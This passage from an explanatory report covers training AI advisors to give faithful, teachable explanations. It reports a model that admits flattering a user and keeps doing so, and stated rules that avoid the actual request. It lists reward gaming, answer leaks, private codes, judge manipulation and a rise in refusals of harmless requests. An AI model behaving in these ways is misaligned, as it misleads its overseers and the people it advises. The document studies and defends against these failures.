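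Most of the benefit of the explanations came from reasons that any competent model could have offered for the same answer. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The normalised gain for the GPT-5 family fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%, and all five families kept roughly nine tenths of their gain. The small loss was consistent across families, which suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about its own decisions that an unrelated model's explanations lack.

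The evidence for human observers is much weaker. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, but with about 700 predictions in each condition, that difference could easily be chance. Their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, so they felt they understood the model better, with little evidence that they did. One volunteer, whose first prediction was right, read an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs and then wrongly predicted that the model would call police work dangerous.

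Model observers in the same study gained far more, about 30 points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. They also agreed with the volunteers' predictions only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A trainer who uses a model as the observer therefore can't assume people would learn the same things from the explanation.

The kind of explanation also matters. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), Hong and Roth had three small models answer questions about Wikipedia passages, with GPT-5-mini as the observer predicting their answers. The observer's accuracy rose by 18 to 24 points when it read reasoning written before the answer, but by only 3 to 4 when it read explanations written afterward. Here too, much of the gain remained when the observer read a different model's reasoning. Llama's reasoning raised accuracy by 24.0 points for predicting Llama and by an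 average of 18.2 for predicting the other models.

The researchers also tried explanations that weren't based on the model's own account. They altered parts of the passage to find which sentence had influenced the answer most, then told the observer which one it was. This produced a gain of 10 to 17 points, much more than the model's own explanation after the fact did. When another model rewrote the same information more fluently, the gain fell to about 2 points.

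### Explanations of surprising behaviour

All of these tests used short questions with tidy answers. In August 2026, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues studied how models behave in ordinary conversations in *Would This Change Your Answer?*. They took real users' requests, collected 30 responses to each, and had an AI investigator look for surprising behaviour. The investigator then edited the request in 5 to 15 ways to find out what caused the behaviour.

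In one case, Google's Gemma 3 said that a line of code produces whole numbers from 2 to 9, when it actually produces 2 to 11. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. The code's two inputs had the names "max" and "min", although they didn't work as a maximum and a minimum. When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

Observers had to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. The models' ordinary explanations did not help any of the five observers, which ranged from a small Gemma model to Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers then trained two models to imitate the investigator's findings, using about 22,000 examples for one and 34,000 for the other. The trained models' explanations helped the weakest observers but misled the strongest, because they confidently named specific causes and were often wrong. Strong observers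 could already predict well from the conversation, so believing a wrong explanation was more likely to make their predictions worse.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their result differs from Mayne's because the tasks differ, and the swapped explanations support this. On a straightforward medical case, a model mostly does what you would expect from a sensible reason, so any sensible reason helps observers predict its behaviour. The August study selected behaviour because it was surprising, and sensible reasons are a poor guide to surprising behaviour. Mayne's observers also saw only the model's answer before they read the explanation, while Karvonen's saw the whole conversation, so the explanation gave them less new information. Neither study separates the effect of the tasks from the effect of what the observers had already seen.

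The second result should worry a town more, because an official most needs a true explanation when the advisor does something odd, and a plausible one is easy to accept. A small model that had to pick two shows from a list of 14 always included *Phineas and Ferb*, and the stated reason was that the show had been a big hit. But the show was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

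The researchers also gave their observers three tools that turn a model's internal activity into readable descriptions, but none of them improved the observers' predictions. One tool's descriptions included the actual cause in only 3 of 479 cases.

### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the answer

A trainer can use the observer's predictions as a reward. Hase and Potts (2026) did this in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* for the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Their main version uses questions with an added cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B.

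1. The model answers the question with the cue and again without it.
2. An observer model reads the reasoning and answer from the version with the cue, and predicts the answer to the version without it.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its own reasoning to say how the cue influenced it. It gets up to ten attempts to produce a version from which the observer predicts correctly.
4. Training makes the reasoning that led to correct predictions more likely and the reasoning that misled the observer less likely.
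5. The researchers repeat the process for up to six rounds.

The model can't succeed by always saying that a cue changed its answer, because it also has to avoid naming a cue that made no difference. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the observer detected 87% of the answers that a cue had changed, up from 12% before training, and raised a false alarm less than 3% of the time. Simply instructing a model to reason faithfully worked much less well. On kinds of cue that the model hadn't seen in training, a score combining detection and false alarms reached 81% with the rewriting step and about 67% with reinforcement learning alone. Reinforcement learning alone also took about five times as long and made the reasoning longer. A small version of the experiment costs about $6 to run.

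In one test, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last donut, and added that they didn't think so. Before training, the model agreed and called the act minor. After training, it gave the same answer, but first it reasoned that most people would find the act unacceptable and wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective."

The training made the model admit to flattery but did not make it flatter less. Hase and Potts intended this, since their reward does not depend on whether a reason is a good one. A loan advisor trained this way might openly say that it refuses people because of their postcode and keep doing so, but the bank would at least know what to fix.

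The method did far less for questions without planted cues. A model wrote the changed versions of these questions, for example by asking which item is least likely instead of most likely. Average accuracy rose by only 2 points, compared with 35 on the combined score for cues. The researchers saw no transfer between the two kinds of question. Cheah (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, also reports success in rewarding models for disclosing what influenced them, but again with planted influences (random words and users' opinions). Rewards of this kind also affect the visible reasoning, which could make it less informative in ways the observer doesn't test.

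### Rewarding rules that match behaviour

A listener may want a general rule more than an explanation of one answer. In *Self-CTRL* (June 2026), Pres, Ruis and colleagues trained models to state rules that fit their own behaviour. They began with a case where they could check the rule exactly. A small Llama model had learned to imitate 100 named coins, each with its own chance of landing heads. For half of the coins it had seen only sequences of flips, and it couldn't state the chances accurately. The researchers scored each stated chance with the logarithmic score, averaged over flips that the model itself produced, so the model earned the highest reward by stating how often its own flips landed heads.

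On ten coins left out of this stage of training, the fit between stated and actual chances rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than stating the average for every coin.

They then applied the idea to refusals:

1. The model describes how it handles a type of request, including what it will refuse and under what conditions.
2. Separately, without seeing that description, it responds to a request of that type.
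3. Eight AI judges with different moral outlooks decide whether the response follows the stated rule.
4. Training changes the rules to fit the responses, the responses to fit the rules, or both.

To test the rules, another model read each one and wrote a request that the first model should refuse. The first model refused 36% of these requests before training and 92% after its rules were trained to fit its responses. Training the responses to fit the rules instead reduced the share of harmful requests it complied with in a standard test from 15% to 0.5%, but raised the share of ordinary harmless requests it refused from 1% to 10%.

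The 92% figure is partly inflated by rules that don't address the request. One user asked the model to read applicants' personal statements and highlight minority candidates who might struggle with a university's "traditional values". Before training, the model's rule prohibited promoting discrimination, but the model offered to help anyway. After training, it still offered to help, but its rule for such requests mentioned only things like suicide instructions, recipes for explosives and the home addresses of public figures. All eight judges accepted the response as consistent with this rule, although their instructions told them to reject rules that didn't address the request. Almost any model refuses to explain how to make explosives, so a tester who writes requests based on such a rule will see many refusals, but the user will learn nothing about how the model treats minority applicants.

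In a fairer test, using 400 borderline requests written without reference to the trained rules, the rules' normalised gain rose from −0.09 to 0.81. This suggests that the rules had become a much better guide to the model's behaviour despite the trick.

### How these rewards go wrong

An advisor can raise its score by becoming easier to predict. A loan advisor that refuses everyone, and says so, is completely faithful but useless. Pres and colleagues had to penalise needless refusals to prevent this, and they warn that the reward may discourage strategies that work well but are hard to put into words. For example, the flood advisor might drop groundwater from its forecasts and close every road at 20 millimetres of rain, because officials find that rule easy to apply. Hase and Potts found a milder form of the problem on two of their four sets of questions without cues. An observer who saw only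 the model's answers improved as well, so the answers had become more predictable but the reasoning was no more informative.

To prevent this, a trainer should keep rewarding correct answers and compare the observer with one who never sees the explanation. The trainer can also penalise changes to the model's answers. Karvonen and colleagues tried this when they trained a model to predict its own behaviour, and its ordinary responses barely changed.

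The explanation can also leak the answer to the test question. In the donut case, the explanation included the answer the model would have given without the user's opinion, which was what the observer had to predict. That admission was useful. But a loan advisor that predicts a question about a slightly higher income could write, "I would still refuse if the applicant earned £1,000 more." The observer would copy this and the advisor would be rewarded, but the officer would still know nothing about postcodes.

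*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) avoids leaks by giving observers only the parts of the input that mattered most, instead of free text. *Translate Policy to Language* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) rewards explanations that let a third party work out a decision, and hides the decision from the model that writes them so that it can't just restate it. But this model then has to guess the decision, so it may argue convincingly for the decision instead of explaining what caused it. A better protection for the loan advisor is to draw several changed questions at random after the advisor has written its explanation, as in the exam proposal.

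Training improves the explanations only for the kinds of change that the trainer tests. Hase and Potts's method raised the combined score for cues in favour of an answer from 34% to 72%, but for cues against an answer, such as a note marking it as incorrect, the score rose only from 53% to 57%. Pres and colleagues found a similar limit with a model that rarely refused anything, because the judges had no refusals to test its rules against.

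Some changed questions test the wrong thing. Mayne and colleagues give the example of a model that compares weights to explain why a hummingbird is heavier than a pea. If the changed question asks whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the observer has to guess what weight the model would give for a dollar bill, and the explanation can't help. Observers can also score well without using the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, published in September 2026, reports that model observers scored above 0.7 on several datasets when given only the task and the possible answers. They were probably working out the right answer, which the tested model usually gave too. Hase and Potts guarded against this in their questions without cues by keeping only those where the observer's own answer differed from the model's.

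A trainer can measure the causes directly instead of relying on an observer. For the flood advisor, the trainer could take 200 past storms, lengthen the official's message, leave the weather data alone and count how many forecasts change. If many do, every rationale that mentions only soaked ground is unfaithful, however well it reads. Karvonen and colleagues' investigations cost $1 to $2 each, so a trainer could run them regularly and reward rationales that name the causes found. Such tests find only the causes someone thinks to vary, so the trainer should include details that ought not to matter, like the length of a message or the order of a list.

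## Combining the rewards and watching for gaming

A town may want its flood advisor to be right, teach the official and give its real reasons. No single reward covers all three. Four questions help the town choose among the rewards.

1. **Will the outcome become known?** The river settles every forecast by noon, so the town can reward right answers and improvements in the official's forecast. Nobody will ever learn whether the flood defence it didn't build would have been better, so for that advice it has to reward something about the argument.
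2. **Can someone weaker than the advisor check the answer?** If so, the town can reward solutions that pass the check. If the working is too long, a debate can narrow it down to one disputed point.
3. **Will the official face similar cases alone?** If so, the town should test the official on a new case. If not, rewarding teaching costs reading time and brings little in return.
4. **Does the advisor have interests of its own?** If it does, or if nobody knows, the town needs extra checks on whatever reward it has chosen.

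The outcome comes first because a trainer who knows it can see when any of the other rewards has gone wrong.

| Kind of answer | Reward that fits | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome known, advisor always available | Right answers | Keep a record of accuracy |
| Outcome known, listener has information of their own | Improvement in the listener's forecast | Give no reward for a bare answer |
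| Listener will face similar cases alone | Score on a new case afterwards | Test on listeners left out of training |
| Outcome unknown, working short enough to check | Acceptance by a weaker checker | Measure both kinds of checker error |
| Outcome unknown, working too long to check | Verdict in a debate | Limit length and test the judge |
| Experts have written up past cases | Match with the experts' account | Subtract the match with unrelated cases |
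| Advisor may have its own interests | Any of these, plus a reward for reasons that predict its behaviour | Log what it looks up |

### Testing one conversation in twenty

Testing people is the expensive part. Using a person in every training dialogue would cost $102,000 by the earlier estimate, but testing a random 5% of dialogues would cost about $5,100. To keep the average reward the same, the trainer multiplies the gain by 20 in the tested dialogues and gives 0 in the rest.

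Suppose the average gain is 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The average reward is 0.05 × 20 × 0.2 = 0.2, as before. The variance rises from 0.16 to

0.05 × 20² × (0.4² + 0.2²) − 0.2² = 3.96

which is about 25 times as much. The trainer therefore needs about 25 times as many conversations to measure the average equally well, and a twentieth of those is slightly more tests than before. Random auditing saves nothing if the trainer could simply hold fewer conversations and test them all. It makes sense when the conversations are happening anyway, as with an advisor already in use, or when a cheap measure can cover the untested ones.

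A student model can provide that measure. It reads every conversation and takes the test, and its gain is the advisor's reward. In the 5% of conversations where the person is also tested, the trainer adds 20 times the difference between the person's gain and the student model's. The student model's mistakes then cancel out on average, so an advisor that learns to exploit them earns no extra reward in the long run.

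| What an untested conversation earns | Typical error of that figure | Variance of the reward | Compared with testing everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 3.96 | 25 times |
| The average gain, 0.2 | 0.40 | 3.20 | 20 times |
| The student model's gain, if fairly accurate | 0.20 | 0.92 | 6 times |

Some training methods also divide each reward by the spread of rewards within its group. That would defeat the simple version of the scheme, because if only one conversation in a group gets a test and the rest earn 0, gains of 0.1 and 0.5 end up with the same value.

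University courses have a similar problem when students grade each other's work and teaching assistants can check only some of it. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, study a simple rule. With probability p, an assistant grades the same work and the student's reward depends on the match. Otherwise the student gets a fixed reward. Careful grading pays once

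p = cost of the effort / (average reward for careful grading − average reward for careless grading)

with both averages taken over checked work. If the effort is worth 0.1 points and the averages are 0.6 and 0.2, a quarter of the work needs checking. Multiplying the rewards by five would cut that to 5%. Larger rewards cost nothing to hand out, but in training they bring the extra noise calculated above.

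Gao and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, none of the general-purpose methods they knew that reward unchecked graders for agreeing with each other reduces the number of checks needed. Students grading an essay can agree without reading it, for instance by basing the grade on its length. Two AI graders might agree by using a similar shortcut, so their agreement is a poor substitute for testing people.

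Some conversations can be checked more often than others. *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (2019) studies how to keep graders honest with as little checking as possible, since assistants must be paid for each check. A town could test 20% of the conversations in which the official changed their mind and 2.5% of the others, multiplying the gains by 5 and 40 respectively. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) suggests scoring the checked work with a proper scoring rule chosen to reward effort.

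Machine-learning researchers have also studied rewards that are only sometimes visible. In *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the learner is penalized each time it looks at its reward, so it has to decide when looking is worth the penalty. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), the learner can press a button to switch monitoring on or off, and loses points while monitoring is on. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) covers cases where some rewards may never be visible.

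An advisor should not be able to influence who gets tested, but it can gain that ability by accident. If people may skip the test, an advisor can improve its record by boring the weakest learners until they leave. The trainer should wait until conversations end to choose which ones to test, and count a missed test as a poor result.

Noise also causes trouble when the trainer adds rewards together. The flood advisor's reward for right answers has a standard deviation of 0.3, while the audited learning reward's is 2.0, so their sum would mostly reflect which conversations happened to get a test. *PEARL* warns that plain averaging can make training unstable and let the most variable reward dominate, and it converts the combined reward into a few fixed levels. With audited rewards, that rounding would change the average that the scaling was meant to preserve. The town could instead count the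 learning reward only when the forecast is right, so that a lucky test result can't make up for a wrong forecast.

### Listeners left out of training

An advisor can get better at teaching one listener model without getting better at teaching others. To detect this, the trainer needs held-out listeners, whose results never affect the reward. The warning sign is a gain that keeps rising on the training listener but stays flat on the held-out ones.

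In this invented example, the trainer measures both every 200 updates.

| Updates | Gain, training listener | Gain, held-out listeners |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 200 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 400 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 600 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| 800 | 0.38 | 0.21 |

A workable rule is to stop training when the held-out gain fails to beat its previous best by 0.03 at two checks in a row, and to keep the version that achieved that best. Here the trainer stops at 800 updates and keeps the version from 400. With 1,600 held-out tests at each check, 0.03 is about twice the standard error of the difference between two checks. Student models can take that many tests cheaply, but people would cost $6,400 a check at $4 a test, so the trainer should save them for the chosen version. That final test also needs new listeners, because picking the best of several checks makes the chosen version look slightly better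 than it is.

In *Learning to Prompt*, Chang, Hogan and colleagues (2026) report a gain in simulation that disappeared with real students. They trained a program to choose among 20 sets of teaching instructions for an AI tutor, depending on the school subject. Another model scored each conversation on 14 yes-or-no features, such as whether the student showed understanding. With simulated students, the program's choices scored 0.694, against 0.647 for the instructions the tutoring company already used. With 359 Dutch high-school students, the program's choices scored 0.565 and the company's instructions 0.569. The program had favoured asking students to teach the subject to the AI, but it switched to supportive coaching after feedback from real students. The live version had less training in simulation, which may explain some of the lost advantage.

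Macina and colleagues warn that a tutor can overfit to the single student model it trains on, and they call for training with varied students. Training raised their largest tutor's gain on that student from 0.22 to 0.29. A separate rating model scored the tutor's replies above human teachers' 89% of the time on one set of real lessons, up from 82% before training, and 82% of the time on another, down from 84%. With 500 replies in each set, the small drop could easily be due to chance.

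Held-out student models won't reveal a habit that works on every language model, such as dictating solutions. Only tests on people would expose it.

### Private codes

An advisor and its listener can also settle on signals that mean nothing to anyone else. Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, studied this in a game between two models. The speaker sees an object with six features, each with ten possible values, and sends up to ten symbols that have no meaning at the start. The listener has to name the features, and both earn reward when it succeeds. They trained on 4,000 of the million possible objects and became almost perfect on them.

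The researchers then trained a new listener on the speaker's messages and tested it on new objects, where it got 58% of the features right. They trained another speaker with a listener that they restarted after every change to the speaker and stopped training before it overfitted. A new listener trained on that speaker's messages got 95%. The first speaker's messages identified each object, but its code had too little structure for a new listener to learn well.

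Student models usually know English from the start and stay fixed while the advisor is trained. The risk is that the advisor finds phrases that have a peculiar effect on one model. For example, the flood advisor might discover that "as the crews know" makes its student model forecast a flood, even though an official would learn nothing from those words.

A trainer can check for such phrases by having another model reword the explanations and measuring how much of the gain remains. Rewording can also lose real information, as Hong and Roth found when they had a model rewrite explanations more fluently. The trainer should therefore reword the untrained advisor's explanations too, and treat the loss as a warning sign only if it is larger for the trained advisor.

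Changing the listener during training makes a private code less useful. *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication* (2019) found that periodically introducing new listeners made the language more structured and easier to teach. One version used several listeners at once, restarting each after 6,000 rounds at staggered times, and gave the speaker their average reward.

Restarting a student model that never learns has no effect, so a tutor's trainer has to rotate among different models. With six models, the trainer might use four in training and hold out two from other developers for testing. An average gain of 0.3 could mean 0.6 with one student and 0 with another, so the trainer should also check the lowest gain. Yang and colleagues' 60 simulated learners may not be varied enough for this, because all those in a subject share one base model, and a phrase that exploits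 that model would probably work on all of them.

### Symptoms and tests

Most of the failures in earlier sections leave a trace that a trainer can look for.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Confirming test |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons shrink while accuracy holds | Reward for answers alone, or a length penalty | Drop the penalty in a second run and compare |
| Scores rise with help but not without it | Tutor gives solutions away | Set a new problem and hide the tutor's words |
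| Student's notes repeat the tutor's message | Dictation | Delete the copied sentences and retest |
| Empty messages earn a gain | Credit for the listener's own practice | Give some listeners only blank messages |
| Tutor stops setting independent work | Test comes after a single lesson | Test after several lessons |
| Listeners feel wiser but score the same | Reward based on their ratings | Test them unaided |
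| Explanations fill up with obvious steps | Reward adds up the marks | Delete those steps and rescore |
| Explanations claim almost nothing | Worst step sets the mark | Count claims and right answers |
| Claims become vaguer | Reward for accuracy alone | Ask questions that need a precise answer |
| One topic disappears | Grader's blind spot | Grade expert-approved steps by topic |
| Text addresses the judge | Manipulation | Delete that text and rescore |
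| The longer side keeps winning | Volume impresses the judge | Limit both sides and rerun |
| Critic objects to everything | No reward for agreeing | Show it correct solutions |
| Nobody can fault a very long argument | Obfuscation | Have an estimator rate each part |
| Forecasts are too extreme | Listener moves only partway | Compare stated chances with outcomes |
| Evidence keeps landing just past the threshold | Selective searching | Read the search log |
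| Advisors report late | Payment depends on speaking order | Collect all reports at once |
| "I can't explain" becomes common | Marks for saying so | Remove those marks |
| Answers become uniform | Reward for being predictable | Have an observer predict without the reasons |
| Sound reasons, odd failures | Unfaithful rationale | Change an irrelevant detail and count changed answers |
| Stated rules never conflict with behaviour | Rules avoid the request | Write borderline requests without seeing the rules |
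| Gain rises on only one listener | Overfitting or a private code | Try new listeners and reworded text |

### What developers reward in practice

Few developers have published accounts of deployed systems that reward teaching. None of the accounts below describes an advisor that writes its own explanations and is rewarded for what people can then do without its help.

The closest is a practice system from CK-12, an American non-profit that publishes free school materials. Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students*, describe how it learns which help to show after a wrong answer, such as a hint or a definition. Human experts wrote all the help, and the system only chooses. Its reward is

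0.4 × (1 if the second attempt is right, otherwise 0) + 0.6 × estimated ability over the whole session

The ability estimate was so noisy that the system often chose badly when it relied on the full formula. It therefore uses the formula only for questions where the data show a clear advantage, and otherwise picks the help that most improves the second attempt. In a live test of 166,000 practice sessions, students did significantly better with this method than with randomly chosen help. The help that was best for the second attempt was not always best for later questions. The reward covers a single session, so it may miss what students forget afterwards.

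Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, used a learning algorithm to choose the difficulty of practice problems in a five-month Python course in Taipei. All the students had the same chatbot, but half got problems in a fixed order. Among the 770 students in the analysis, those whose problems were chosen by the algorithm scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam taken without AI. This is good evidence that such a system can improve unaided work, but the algorithm only chose the exercises and didn't influence the explanations.

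The large AI companies have published less about their rewards. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) says that ChatGPT's study mode runs on written instructions. In a trial with over 300 college students, those offered study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics than students using ordinary online resources, but there was no clear difference in neuroscience. OpenAI is building a set of measurements that it hopes to use to improve its models, and is studying these measurements with nearly 20,000 Estonian students. Stanford SCALE's *OpenAI launches Learning Lab to build evidence base for AI in education* quotes OpenAI calling the existing evidence "early and mixed".

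Google says it tuned Gemini's Guided Learning mode to put understanding ahead of direct answers. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) reports that students using it gained 0.258 standard deviations more in mathematics than a control group, in an eight-week trial with 1,763 students. Ghahramani doesn't say that learning gains were part of the reward. *TeachLM* (2025) describes a model trained so far only to imitate real tutoring conversations. Its developers planned to add reinforcement learning from human feedback, which would reward the responses people prefer, whether or not students learn more from them.
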